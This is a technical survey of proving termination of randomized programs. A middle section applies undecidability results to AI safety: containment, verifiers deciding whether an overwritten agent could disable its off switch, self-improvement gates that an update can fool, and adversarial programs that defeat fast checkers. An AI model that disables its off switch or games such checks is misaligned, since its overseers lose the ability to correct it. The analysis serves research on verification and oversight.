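Such a list proves almost-sure termination (AST). Suppose a program with such a list had a positive chance of running forever. In an endless run, some function must be the one that falls at infinitely many steps. Take the first such function in the list. From some point on, it never rises on average and keeps falling by ε on average, so its average would eventually be negative, which is impossible. The full proof is longer because one can't tell during a run whether that point has arrived, and so can't simply take averages over the runs that have reached it.

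The search is a series of linear programs. In each round, the solver looks for one linear function that ranks as many of the remaining steps as possible and does not rise on average on the others. The algorithm then removes the ranked steps and repeats. On the note-reading program, the first candidate has the form a·n + b·k. Ranking the reading attempts requires b ≥ 2, but then the reset of k raises the function by an amount that grows with n, which no fixed a can offset. So the first round gives b = 0 and a = 5, which ranks only the changes to n. Only the reading attempts remain for the second round, which ranks them with 2k. Ranking as many steps as possible in each round never rules out a solution, so if the search fails, no list of linear functions works with the given invariant. The search runs in polynomial time for programs whose tests are simple conjunctions of linear inequalities.

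But the list may give no running time. *Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales* includes a program that doubles x each time a fair coin lands heads, stops tossing at the first tails, and then counts down from x. The countdown's average starting value is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …, which is infinite, yet two linear functions prove that the program halts with probability 1.

One can recover a bound if no step raises a lower-priority function by more than a fixed amount on average. Suppose the agent always rereads the same five notes, so that k restarts at 5. With ten subtasks, the first function, 5n, starts at 50, so n changes at most 50 times on average. Each change raises 2k by at most 10, and 2k starts at 10, so the average number of reading attempts is at most 50 × 10 + 10 = 510. The average total is therefore at most 560 steps, compared with a true average of 550.

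The same paper gives a way to prove termination one loop at a time, as Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns had tried to do. Once the inner loops are proved to terminate, the outer loop's proof needs only a function that falls on average in the outer loop's own code, does not rise on average in the inner loops, and stays non-negative everywhere, including inside the inner loops.

For their experiments, Agrawal, Chatterjee and Novotný added randomness to around fifty small non-random programs abstracted from real code, such as sorting routines. In some versions each loop skipped its body half the time, and others also added random noise between −1 and 1 to each assignment. The search found certificates of one to three functions for most of the programs in their main table, and never took more than 0.22 seconds. They also generated long artificial programs. The longest had 12,296 lines and took 73 minutes,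 most of it spent finding invariants, with less than two and a half minutes spent searching for the certificate.

### When may a function go negative?

Requiring every function in the list to be non-negative at all times is often too strict. Takisaka, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales with Lazy Lower Bounds*, give this example:

```
x := 0
while x < 5:
    if y < 10:  y := y + (random number from 1 to 2)
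    else:       x := x + (random number from 1 to 2)
```

The natural measure of the work left on y is 12 − y, since the last increment can bring y almost to 12. But y may start at any value, and if it starts at 1,000, the measure is −988, even though y no longer matters and the program halts after a few passes.

For ordinary programs, it is enough that a function is non-negative at the steps where it is the one that has to fall. The same relaxation fails for random programs. In the following loop, the chance of success halves on every pass:

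```
t := 1
while not done:
    t := t + 1
    with probability 1/2^t:  done := true
```

The loop runs forever with probability about 58%. Let V₂ be 0 before each toss and −2^t just after a successful one. V₂ then falls by exactly 1 on average at every toss. The step after a success sets "done" to true and lowers V₁, so the relaxed condition does not restrict the value −2^t. As with the rare, enormous drops in the previous section, the falling average does not guarantee that the program halts.

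Chatterjee, Goharshady and others proposed a repair in 2021. They require a function to be non-negative at the steps where it or a lower-priority function has to fall. They also require its average value to be non-negative over the outcomes in which a higher-priority function takes over. In the loop above, that average is 2^(−t) × (−2^t) = −1, so their rule rejects the false proof. But it also rejects the natural proof for the program with x and y, because tools count the loop test as a separate step, and a third function has to fall there while 12 − y may be negative.

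Takisaka and colleagues found a more permissive rule by working out when negative values make a proof unsound. Their test replaces every negative value with the same small constant, −ε, and checks whether the averages still fall. The false proof fails this test because V₂ would then fall by only ε/2^t per toss. The unsoundness comes from drops that get larger as they get less likely. If a program's arithmetic is linear and its branch probabilities are fixed numbers, a function that can drop below zero at a coin toss does so with at least some fixed probability, so the drops can't keep getting less likely.

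For such programs, it is enough that the function due to fall is non-negative and that higher-priority functions, once negative, stay negative until a function above them takes over. The random quantities must also have either a limited range or tails that shrink quickly, as in the normal distribution. To keep the search linear, the software uses a slightly stricter rule. Each function must either be non-negative while lower-priority functions are due to fall, or never increase at those steps whatever the random outcome. The measure 12 − y never increases, so it satisfies this rule.

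They then ran several searches on 135 programs, mostly versions of the ones that Agrawal, Chatterjee and Novotný had used.

| Which functions must be non-negative at a step | Programs proved to halt |
|---|---|
| All of them | 98 |
| The one due to fall and those above it | 105 |
| The one due to fall, plus the rule for those above it | 119 |

The middle row is at least as permissive as the 2021 rule, which had no available implementation. The new search had two versions, a quick one that runs in polynomial time and an exhaustive one that can take exponential time. Both solved the same 119 programs, but nobody has proved that the quick version always finds a certificate when the exhaustive one does.

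### Amber: proving and refuting

Each of these searches either finds a termination proof or gives no answer. Amber, a tool that Moosbrugger, Bartocci, Katoen and Kovács presented in 2021, also looks for proofs that a program does not terminate. It handles single loops whose variables change by polynomial formulas with random terms, and it takes its candidate function from the loop condition. If the loop runs while x > 0, the candidate is x.

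Amber also relaxes the conditions so that they need to hold only from some pass onwards. Suppose x changes by 50 − t on average in pass t. Then x rises at first, so it is not a ranking supermartingale, but from pass 51 it falls by at least 1 on average in each pass. The first 50 passes take a finite time, so they can't prevent termination. Amber determines the eventual behaviour from how fast the polynomials grow, and the user doesn't have to supply a template or an invariant.

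The subtask loop illustrates the answers such a tool can give. At p = 0.6, the tool has to prove PAST. At p = 0.5, the loop is a symmetric random walk, so the tool has to prove AST and refute PAST. At p = 0.4, the tool has to refute AST. The list then grows by an average of 0.2 subtasks per pass, in steps of limited size, so the loop may never end. If it starts with ten subtasks, the loop halts with probability (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%.

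Amber's restriction to single loops and the lexicographic method's inability to handle p = 0.5 both matter in practice. Takisaka and colleagues point out that their lists of functions cannot prove that the symmetric random walk halts, while the rule by McIver and Morgan's group, which can, uses a single function and typically struggles with nested loops.

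## What no algorithm can decide, and what follows for AI, 2014 to 2026

Every tool in the previous section fails on some programs that halt, and so will any future tool. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. The same limit applies to randomized programs, because they include ordinary programs as a special case. The problem is harder for randomized programs, and logicians have a scale that measures how much harder.

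Since 2016, several papers have used results of this kind to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of an advanced AI system. The strength of these arguments depends on which programs the guarantee has to cover.

### Counting quantifiers

The scale, called the arithmetical hierarchy, classifies yes-or-no questions by how many alternating quantifiers ("there is", "for all") must come before a condition that a computer can check in finite time.

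An ordinary program halts if there is a number k such that it has halted after k steps. This statement has one quantifier, "there is", and a computer can check any given k by running the program for k steps. Logicians classify such statements as Σ⁰₁. The Σ means that the formula begins with "there is", the 1 is the number of blocks of quantifiers, and the 0 means that the quantifiers range over numbers. A formula that begins with "for all" gets a Π instead. A program runs forever if, for all k, it has not halted after k steps, so the question of whether it runs forever is Π⁰₁.

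Trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually confirm a yes answer to a Σ⁰₁ question, but the search never ends if the answer is no. For the hardest questions with two alternating quantifiers, no search is sure to confirm either answer.

A randomized program without nondeterministic choices is AST if its probability of having halted gets arbitrarily close to 1, meaning that for every δ > 0 there is a k such that P(T ≤ k) > 1 − δ. For given values of δ and k, a computer can check this inequality by following every possible sequence of coin tosses for k steps and adding up the probabilities of those that led to a halt. For the program that tosses a coin until it gets heads, δ = 0.001 requires k = 10 tosses. AST is a Π⁰₂ question because its definition has the form "for all δ, there is a k" followed by a condition that a computer can check.

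PAST requires the expected running time, P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + …, to be finite. This means there is a number c such that, for all k, the first k terms add up to less than c, so PAST is a Σ⁰₂ question.

These formulas leave open whether a cleverer one could manage with fewer quantifiers. Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination*, proved that none can. They had already shown this for AST in a 2014 preprint, *Analyzing Expected Outcomes and Almost–Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs is Hard*. AST is Π⁰₂-complete, which means that an algorithm can translate every Π⁰₂ question into a question about whether some program is AST. Their proof starts from a question that logicians already knew to be Π⁰₂-complete, namely whether an ordinary program Q halts on every input. From Q they build this program:

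```
i := 0
while (a fair coin lands heads):
    i := i + 1
run Q on input number i
```

Every input has some chance of coming up, so the new program is AST exactly when Q halts on all of them. If Q runs forever on input number 20 alone, the new program fails to halt with probability 1/2^21, about one in two million, so it is not AST.

Their construction for PAST turns Q into a new program that simulates Q on each input in order, one step at a time, and tosses a coin after each step to decide whether to go on. Whenever Q halts on an input, the new program runs for 2^x extra steps, where x is the number of tosses so far, and then moves to the next input. A run gets this far with probability 1/2^x, so each delay adds exactly one step to the expected running time. If Q halts on every input, there are infinitely many delays and the expected running time is infinite. If Q runs forever on some input,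 the delays stop and the expected running time is finite. So the new program is PAST exactly when Q fails to halt on at least one input.

| Question | Formula | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Does an ordinary program halt on a given input? | there is a k | Σ⁰₁ |
| Does an ordinary program halt on every input? | for all inputs, there is a k | Π⁰₂ |
| Is a randomized program AST on a given input? | for all δ, there is a k | Π⁰₂ |
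| Is it AST on every input? | for all inputs and all δ, there is a k | Π⁰₂ |
| Is it PAST on a given input? | there is a c such that, for all k | Σ⁰₂ |
| Is it PAST on every input? | for all inputs, there is a c such that, for all k | Π⁰₃ |

The hierarchy also implies that no computer-checkable system of certificates can cover every AST program. If every AST program had a finite certificate that a computer could check, one could confirm that a program is AST by trying all possible certificates in turn. That would make AST a Σ⁰₁ question, which it isn't. The same goes for PAST and BAST. Every BAST program with countably many states does have a ranking supermartingale, as shown earlier, but there may be no way to verify the function's conditions at infinitely many states. Relatively complete proof rules, which a later section covers, get around this by taking all true statements of arithmetic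 as given.

Kaminski and Katoen show that a computer can approximate the expected value of a program's output from below by simulating longer and longer runs, but that no algorithm can approximate it from above for every program. Likewise, longer simulations keep improving a lower bound on an agent's expected cost, but an upper bound requires a proof.

### The Hydra game

When a program has nondeterministic choices, each definition of termination begins with "for every scheduler". A scheduler is an infinite object because it specifies a choice for every possible history, so this quantifier ranges over functions instead of numbers.

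The extra quantifier does not raise the complexity of AST or BAST. Within k steps a scheduler can face only finitely many histories, so a computer can try every combination of choices. For AST, a single k must also work for all schedulers. If no such k existed, one could construct a scheduler for which no k works. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana prove that AST is still Π⁰₂-complete and BAST Σ⁰₂-complete.

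PAST is different because each scheduler may have its own bound c, and checking finitely many steps doesn't reveal whether a scheduler has one. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana prove that PAST is Π¹₁-complete, so it is harder than every question in the arithmetical hierarchy. The superscript 1 marks a quantifier over functions.

They illustrate the difficulty with a game adapted from one that Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris published in 1982. Hercules fights a Hydra shaped like a tree. In each round he cuts off a head, which is a leaf of the tree. If the head was far enough from the root, the Hydra grows new ones. Before it does, it may try to evolve any number of times, and a scheduler decides how often it tries. Each attempt has a 1/2 probability of killing the Hydra and ending the game. If the Hydra survives, its capacity to grow heads quadruples.

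Take a Hydra with one head on one neck. In their count, it survives n attempts with probability 1/2^(n+1) and grows 4^n − 1 new heads. These are all attached to the root, so they do not grow back, but Hercules needs more than 4^n further steps to cut them off. Suppose that a ranking supermartingale V existed, scaled to fall by at least 1 per step on average. V is never less than the expected number of remaining steps, so it would exceed 4^n for the many-headed Hydra. Since V cannot rise on average, its value for the one-headed Hydra would have to be at least

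4^n / 2^(n+1) = 2^(n−1).

This is 1,024 when n = 11 and over a million when n = 21. The scheduler can pick any n, so no real number is large enough.

The game is nevertheless PAST. For any fixed scheduler, each coin toss either ends the game or lets it continue, so only one sequence of tosses keeps the Hydra alive. If the scheduler stops evolving in every round, the game ends after finitely many rounds even along that sequence, as Kirby and Paris proved for their version. If the scheduler keeps evolving forever in some round, the coin kills the Hydra after two attempts on average. The expected length is finite in both cases.

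Ranking such a game requires ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, is larger than every whole number, and after it come ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Ordinals can be used in a termination proof because every decreasing sequence of them ends after finitely many steps. The one-headed Hydra has rank ω, and once it has grown its heads, its rank drops to the number of heads. Taller Hydras need much larger ordinals. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana show that ranking PAST programs in general requires all the ordinals that a computer program can describe.

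Their hardness proof uses the same trick of offsetting an event's low probability with a long delay. It starts from the Π¹₁-complete problem of deciding whether a tree, whose nodes may have infinitely many children, has no infinite branch. The scheduler picks a child by answering "continue" some number of times and then "stop", and after each answer a coin flip may end the program. After each pick, the program runs enough extra steps to add at least one to its expected running time. If the tree has an infinite branch, a scheduler that follows it makes the expected running time infinite.

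An agent designer can avoid these problems by aiming for BAST, which requires a single bound to hold for every scheduler. The Hydra causes them only when that requirement is absent.

### Programs that an algorithm can decide

Algorithms can always decide termination for some restricted kinds of programs, the simplest being those with finitely many states. If such a program makes no nondeterministic choices, it halts with probability 1 exactly when every reachable state has some path to a halt, because the program keeps getting another chance to follow one. The exact probabilities don't matter as long as they are not zero.

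When a system has infinitely many states, the transition probabilities can affect whether it terminates with probability 1. The subtask loop has a path from every n down to 0, but at p = 0.4 it usually runs forever. *Regular Model Checking for Systems with Effectively Regular Reachability Relation* (2025) proves that almost-sure termination (AST) is undecidable for one class of infinite systems, even if each state has finitely many successors, all equally likely.

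A language model has finitely many contexts, but too many to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens, there are up to 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 full contexts. A computer examining 10^18 of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers whether programs that use at most m bits of memory ever perform a forbidden action. Any checker that is always right, however clever, needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of these programs. The difficult program runs the checker on its own code and then performs the forbidden action exactly when the checker rules that out, so a checker that answers after too few steps is wrong about it.

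Other decidable classes have infinitely many states but simple arithmetic. The subtask loop belongs to one of them, the constant-probability programs of Giesl and colleagues, which only add constants to their variables and for which the sign of the drift gives the answer. Meyer and Giesl (2025), in *Deciding Termination of Simple Randomized Loops*, allow multiplication. Their loops choose at random between two linear updates, for example

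```
while x > y:
    with probability 1/2:  x := 2 * x
    otherwise:             y := 3 * y
```

For positive y, this loop has a finite expected running time because tripling eventually outgrows doubling. But if x = 1 and y = 0, it runs forever. Meyer and Giesl proved that an algorithm can decide whether the expected running time is finite for all inputs and, if it isn't, can produce an input that makes it infinite. The two updates must give the same result in either order, so that the result after k passes depends only on how many times each was applied, not on which of the 2^k possible orders occurred. They must also be diagonalizable, which means that in suitable coordinates each update multiplies every variable by a constant.

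For some recursive programs, an algorithm can use polynomial equations to decide whether they are AST. Let q be the probability that the subtask loop ever gets from n to n − 1. By the reasoning of the first section, q = p + (1 − p)q², whose solutions are 1 and p/(1 − p). The true probability is the smaller of the two, so the loop is AST exactly when p is at least 1/2. *On Higher-Order Probabilistic Verification via the Weighted Relational Model of Linear Logic* (Dal Lago, Fiorillo and Pistone, 2026) extends this kind of argument to a class of recursive programs that pass functions to one another as arguments. Programs in an earlier class could use each argument at most once, while programs in the new class can use each one a bounded number of times. Polynomial equations still describe how these programs behave, so an algorithm can decide whether they are AST.

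### What the arguments about AI quantify over

Most of the arguments about AI rest on Rice's theorem of 1953, according to which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem applies only to properties of a program's behavior, not of its text. For example, an algorithm can easily check whether a program contains the word "while".

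*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, one writes a new program that first runs M on w and then behaves like some program that has the property. The new program has the property if M halts, and never does anything if M doesn't. The proof assumes that a program that never does anything lacks the property (otherwise one swaps the roles). An algorithm that recognized the property would therefore solve the halting problem. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof without any self-reference, so the theorem doesn't depend on paradoxical programs that refer to themselves.

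Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this reasoning to harm. They described a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then executes a routine that harms humans, so it does harm if and only if the computation halts. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. To extend this result to a single superintelligent machine, they assumed that the machine can simulate any other program and that its language contains an operation that harms humans. They concluded that containment is impossible in principle.

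The theorem is correct, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. No checker can correctly judge every input to a fixed machine that actually runs whatever program it receives and then does harm, but a machine that can run any program need not behave this way. For example, a Python interpreter can run any program, but if its owner has removed every way for it to act on the outside world, one can prove that no program will make it send an email. The paper also defines containment as blocking harmful runs and allowing all others. A strategy that sometimes blocks harmless runs fails this definition but might still be good protection.

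Alfonseca and colleagues consider formal verification and reject it. They argue that it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. But all the example programs in the earlier sections are written in a general-purpose language, and a proof can treat input from the world as a nondeterministic choice. A better reason to be pessimistic about proving an AI harmless is that nobody has a formal definition of harm, which is much harder to define than halting. That problem would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

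Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also start from Rice's theorem but draw a more useful conclusion. Their theorem covers arbitrary AI models, so they recommend building models from components with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, a neural network that performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications always halts. Running the network in an agent loop removes this guarantee, and they restore it with a step counter that forces the system into a final state.

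They also argue that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable. This is true for inputs of a fixed length, because one can in principle run the system on all of them. It is false when inputs can be any length. For example, a program could take a number n, run some other program for n steps, and output 1 if that program has halted and 0 otherwise. It always halts, but deciding whether it outputs 1 for some n means deciding whether the other program halts. A guarantee of halting may also mean very little in practice. Melo and colleagues mention 2^80 steps as a tractable limit, which would take 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

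### When someone else picks the program

A designer can choose to write only provable programs, but an attacker who takes over the agent won't. Nayebi (2025) considers this case in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which also presents his design for agents that accept correction. A verifier has to decide whether an agent whose values may have been overwritten could ever misbehave, for example by disabling its off switch. Nayebi constructs an agent that misbehaves exactly when an arbitrary program halts, and places it in an environment that does nothing. A verifier that was always right would therefore solve the halting problem, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every pair of agent and environment. It makes sense to consider all programs here because the attacker may pick any of them.

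A corollary is meant to show that stronger overseers face the same barrier. It gives the overseer an oracle, a device that answers questions no algorithm can decide, such as whether a program halts, but it also lets the agents use the oracle. An overseer with a halting oracle could decide whether agents without one can misbehave, as long as a finite record is enough to show each violation. The corollary also places the set of agents that can misbehave on the Π side of the hierarchy. That set belongs on the Σ side, because the formula in the proof describes the agents that never misbehave. This error does not affect the undecidability result.

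Nayebi then limits the question to a fixed number of interaction steps, H, and states that a randomized algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. The algorithm in the proof estimates this probability by simulating many runs, adds noise to protect privacy, and reports "safe" if the estimate is below 1/4. The proof therefore does not establish the claim, because an agent that commits a violation in 10% of runs would usually pass.

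Taking more samples would not solve the problem. Suppose an agent sets 100 true-or-false variables at random and misbehaves only if they satisfy a certain logical formula. If exactly one combination does, the probability of a violation is 1/2^100, and sampling will practically never reveal it. Deciding whether the probability is exactly zero amounts to deciding whether the formula has no solution, and nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for that, randomized or not. Sampling can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If an agent violated its rules in 1% of runs or more, the chance of seeing 300 clean runs in a row would be at most 5%. That result holds only for the simulated environment.

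*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that propose changes to their own code. An automated gate is supposed to accept a change exactly when it improves the agent. The paper constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Making the gate random doesn't solve this, because a computer can follow all its possible coin tosses and calculate how likely it is to accept. If the gate scores each of finitely many updates over a limited time, it can find an improvement whenever there is one, but only in the time-limited score. The paper describes a chain of updates in which this score rises in every round while the true score falls.

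To see how often such programs come up by accident, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and found that 1.6% of them performed a forbidden action. Running the programs for 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, while running them for 128 steps missed none at any program length. He then tried eight checkers on programs written to defeat them. The seven faster checkers were wrong every time, and the only one that gave right answers ran each program for its entire time budget. A short test may therefore work well for ordinary code, but it doesn't protect against an opponent who knows the test.

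### One program built to be provable

None of these theorems rules out a proof about a particular program. For a single program, the question "does it halt?" has one fixed answer, so either the algorithm that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is correct. Decidability is about infinite families of programs, though a proof may still be missing for a single one. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

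Someone who wants a provable program can avoid writing one like that. Here is an agent loop with a cap:

```
c := 200
while n > 0 and c > 0:
    c := c - 1
    n := (nondeterministic choice: any whole number)
```

The last line stands for everything that the model and its tools may do in one pass. Since c falls by 1 on every pass, the loop halts after at most 200 passes. The proof holds for any model, including one chosen by an attacker. It requires that each pass ends, which the harness can ensure with a time limit on every call, and that the model and its tools cannot change c or the harness.

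Halting is easy to guarantee here because the harness enforces it from outside. Pérez-Acle shows that with a time budget it is decidable whether the agent does something forbidden during those 200 passes, but in the worst case a checker can do little better than run the program for the whole budget. The harness can also watch for the forbidden action and block it, if a computer can recognize it.

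He also shows what can be confirmed about programs that have unlimited time. If a program must never perform a certain action, one can confirm every violation by watching it run, but no method can confirm that every compliant program complies. If a program must eventually answer every request, no method can confirm all the violations or all the compliant programs. A stop button without a deadline is a requirement of the second kind. Adding a deadline, such as ten seconds, moves it to the first kind, because a violation is then visible once the deadline passes.

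One can also accept only programs that come with a proof. Similarly, the Linux kernel has a verifier that admits users' small extension programs only if it can prove them safe. This approach rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound set of rules n bits long fails to admit some safe program of about the same length, and he measures the loss for very small finite systems. The simplest rule against forbidden actions rejects any system that contains one, even if it is unreachable. This rule admits 72% of the safe systems with three states but only 47% of those with five. For the requirement that every request gets an answer, the simplest rule rejects any system that contains a cycle, and in these small systems it rejected none that met the requirement.

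## Programs that halt without a finite expected running time, 2018 to 2026

At p = 0.5, the subtask loop is the symmetric random walk from the first section. It halts with probability 1, but its expected running time is infinite, so it has no ranking supermartingale. The obvious candidate, V = n, stays constant on average instead of decreasing.

Half of the runs that start with ten subtasks end within about 220 passes. But about 8% last more than 10,000 passes and 0.8% last more than a million, and these long runs make the average number of passes infinite.

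This boundary case matters because nobody knows an agent's success rate exactly. Suppose someone watches 1,000 passes and sees the agent close a subtask on 520 of them. The usual 95% confidence interval for p then runs from 0.489 to 0.551. Within that range, an agent with ten open subtasks could behave in very different ways:

| p | Probability of halting | Expected number of passes |
|---|---|---|
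| 0.551 | 1 | 98 |
| 0.52 | 1 | 250 |
| 0.501 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.489 | 64% | infinite |

Distinguishing p = 0.501 from p = 0.5 would take about a million passes. A proof that uses V = n as a ranking supermartingale needs p to exceed one half by a fixed margin. The rules below need no margin, so they also work for an agent whose success rate falls towards one half as its list grows. With V = n, they still require that p never drop below one half, which the 1,000 passes do not show.

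### A guaranteed chance of progress

McIver and Morgan (2016), in *A new rule for almost-certain termination of probabilistic- and demonic programs*, allowed V to stay level on average, as long as it also has a guaranteed chance of falling. McIver and colleagues gave the rule its general form in 2018. To prove that a loop halts, one looks for a non-negative function V of the state and two functions of V's value, ρ(v) and d(v). In every reachable state s in which the loop is still running, they must satisfy these conditions:

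- V(s) > 0;
- whatever the scheduler picks, the average value of V after the next pass is at most V(s);
- whatever the scheduler picks, the next pass lowers V by at least d(V(s)) with probability at least ρ(V(s)).

Both ρ(v) and d(v) must be positive for every positive number v, and neither may increase as v increases. If such functions exist, the loop halts with probability 1 under every scheduler.

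The proof combines the older rule from McIver and Morgan's 2005 book with the fact that V does not rise on average.

1. Pick a ceiling H above V(start), and cut a run off as soon as V exceeds H. Until then, each pass lowers V by at least d(H) with probability at least ρ(H). The 2005 rule, applied to V/d(H) rounded up, then shows that with probability 1 the run either halts or hits the cut-off.
2. Let e be the probability of hitting the cut-off. V is above H at that moment, so these runs contribute at least e·H to the average value of V. That average is at most V(start), so e ≤ V(start)/H.
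3. The loop therefore halts with probability at least 1 − V(start)/H. This is true for every H, however large, so the probability is 1.

For the subtask loop at p = 0.5, the proof can use V = n, ρ = 1/2 and d = 1, because the average of n does not change and each pass lowers n by 1 with probability 1/2. The proof also implies that a list starting with ten subtasks has at most a 1% probability of ever growing beyond H = 1,000 subtasks.

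The same V works if a scheduler decides whether a failed pass opens one new subtask or none, but not if a failed pass can open two. Let q be the probability that the loop ever gets from n subtasks to n − 1 when every failed pass opens two. Then q = 1/2 + q³/2, and the relevant solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%. McIver and colleagues give this figure for an equivalent recursive procedure. Starting from ten subtasks, the loop would halt with probability q^10, which is less than 1%.

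Because ρ and d may depend on V, the rule also covers loops whose progress slows as they run. Suppose that with n subtasks open, the agent closes one with probability n/(2n + 1) and otherwise opens one. The probability of closing a subtask is 1/3 when one is open and 10/21 when ten are, and it is always below one half, so the list grows on average from every state. The loop nevertheless halts with probability 1. The proof uses V = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Closing a subtask lowers V by 1/n and opening one raises it by 1/(n + 1). Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel. Here ρ = 1/3, and d is 1/n when n subtasks are open. McIver and colleagues show that no linear function would work as V.

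In another of their examples, a loop halts on its first pass with probability 1/2, on the next with probability 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. If x counts passes from 1, the function V = x stays level on average, with ρ(v) = 1/(v + 1) and d = 1. The probability of still running after k passes is 1/(k + 1), which approaches zero. It would not approach zero if the chance of halting halved on every pass, as in the loop from an earlier section that runs forever with probability 58%.

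The rule requires d to be positive for every positive v, including values that V never reaches, and this excludes some false proofs. At p = 0.4 the subtask loop usually runs forever, yet V = 1 − (2/3)^n stays level on average and falls on 40% of passes. As n grows, V approaches 1 and its falls shrink towards zero. The rule does not apply because d(1) would have to be no larger than any of these falls, and no positive number is that small.

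McIver and colleagues also use functions like this one to prove that a loop has a chance of running forever. This holds from some state if V is bounded and not constant, and its expected value after each step equals its current value. Their statement also needs V to have the same value in all halted states. Without that condition, it would wrongly imply that a fair random walk that stops at 0 or 10 has a chance of running forever, since V = x meets the other conditions. That walk halts with probability 1.

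### How slowly the long runs die out

The 2018 rule gives no estimate of how long a run will last. *New Approaches for Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs* (Huang, Fu and Chatterjee, 2018) gives one by placing different conditions on V. V must be positive while the loop runs and 0 once it has halted, and it must not rise on average. Each pass must also change V, up or down, by at least some fixed δ > 0 on average, and never by more than some fixed amount. The loop then halts with probability 1, and the probability that it lasts k passes or more is at most a constant divided by √k.

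For the subtask loop with p = 0.5 and ten subtasks, the formula in the proof gives a probability of at most 43% that the loop reaches 10,000 passes and at most 4.5% that it reaches a million. The true probabilities are about 8% and 0.8%, so the bound is roughly five times too high. Raising the cap on passes by a factor of 100 cuts both the bound and the true probability of reaching the cap by a factor of about ten. At p = 0.6, the probability of a long run shrinks exponentially with the number of passes.

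If a single pass can change V by any amount, the bound weakens to a constant divided by the sixth root of k, so cutting the bound by a factor of ten requires raising the cap a millionfold.

The condition of Huang and colleagues gives this extra information but covers fewer loops. McIver and colleagues describe a walk that moves from n with probability 1/n, going up or down with equal probability, and otherwise stays where it is. Their rule proves that the walk halts, with V = n, d = 1 and ρ(v) equal to the smaller of 1/(2v) and 1. But the average movement of V is 1/n, which falls below any fixed δ for large n. McIver and colleagues prove that every other choice of V has the same problem, so the condition of Huang and colleagues can't hold for this walk.

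Huang and colleagues also found a method that allows V to go below zero, but it only covers loops that have no branches and add an independent random amount on each pass. The amount must always come from the same distribution, with an average of at most zero and a finite, non-zero variance. For example, a loop that runs while x ≥ 1 could change x by k with probability 1/2^(|k|+1), for every whole number k except 0. Its last jump can take x arbitrarily far below zero. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many such changes is close to a normal distribution, so from any starting point, x has at least some fixed chance of eventually reaching zero or below. This chance recurs, so the loop halts with probability 1. The false proofs in earlier sections relied on drops that became rarer and larger during the run, which can't happen when the distribution stays the same.

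### Two functions instead of one

In the 2018 rule, V has two jobs. It measures how far the loop is from halting, and it also has to be large in states that the loop is unlikely to reach. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana gave these jobs to separate functions in 2024. Their V is a real number and their U is a whole number. Both are 0 once the program has halted and positive until then, and they must satisfy these conditions:

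- V never rises on average at a random step, and never rises at any other step, whatever the scheduler picks;
- U falls at every step that is not random;
- for every ceiling r, U has an upper limit among the states with V ≤ r, and there is an ε > 0 such that every random step from those states lowers U with probability at least ε.

If V is bounded during a run, U is bounded too, and the 2005 rule shows that such runs halt with probability 1. Runs in which V is unbounded have probability 0, because a non-negative supermartingale converges to a finite value with probability 1.

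For the subtask loop at p = 0.5, U and V can both be n. Having two functions is more useful in a program like this one, which Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana call "the long tail end":

```
x := 2
while (a fair coin lands heads):
    x := 2^x
while x > 0:
    x := x - 1
```

After three heads x is 65,536, and after four it is 2^65,536. U is x + 1 during the coin tosses and x during the countdown. V starts at 2, rises by 1 on heads, falls by 1 on tails and then stays the same until the program halts. Any upper bound on V limits the number of heads, which limits x and U.

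The 2018 rule also works here, but its single function would have to fall at every step of the countdown. That function can at most double with each head without rising on average, while the countdown gets exponentially longer, so each fall would have to be tiny.

### Why every such program has a proof

Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana also proved the converse, that if a program halts with probability 1 under every scheduler, then suitable functions U and V exist. The steps of their construction follow, each with its result for the subtask loop at p = 0.5.

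1. Let U be the number of steps on the shortest path to a halt. If the scheduler can affect this number, take the largest value it can force. In the subtask loop, U = n. If U has an upper limit over all states, V = 1 in every running state completes the proof. Otherwise, V takes more work.
2. Number the reachable states in any order, starting with 0 for the halted state. In the subtask loop, one can number each state by its n.
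3. Let R(i, m) be the highest probability, over all schedulers, of ever reaching a state numbered m or higher from state i. For a fixed m, this probability does not rise on average as the program runs. In the subtask loop, R(i, m) is i/m if i is less than m, and 1 otherwise.
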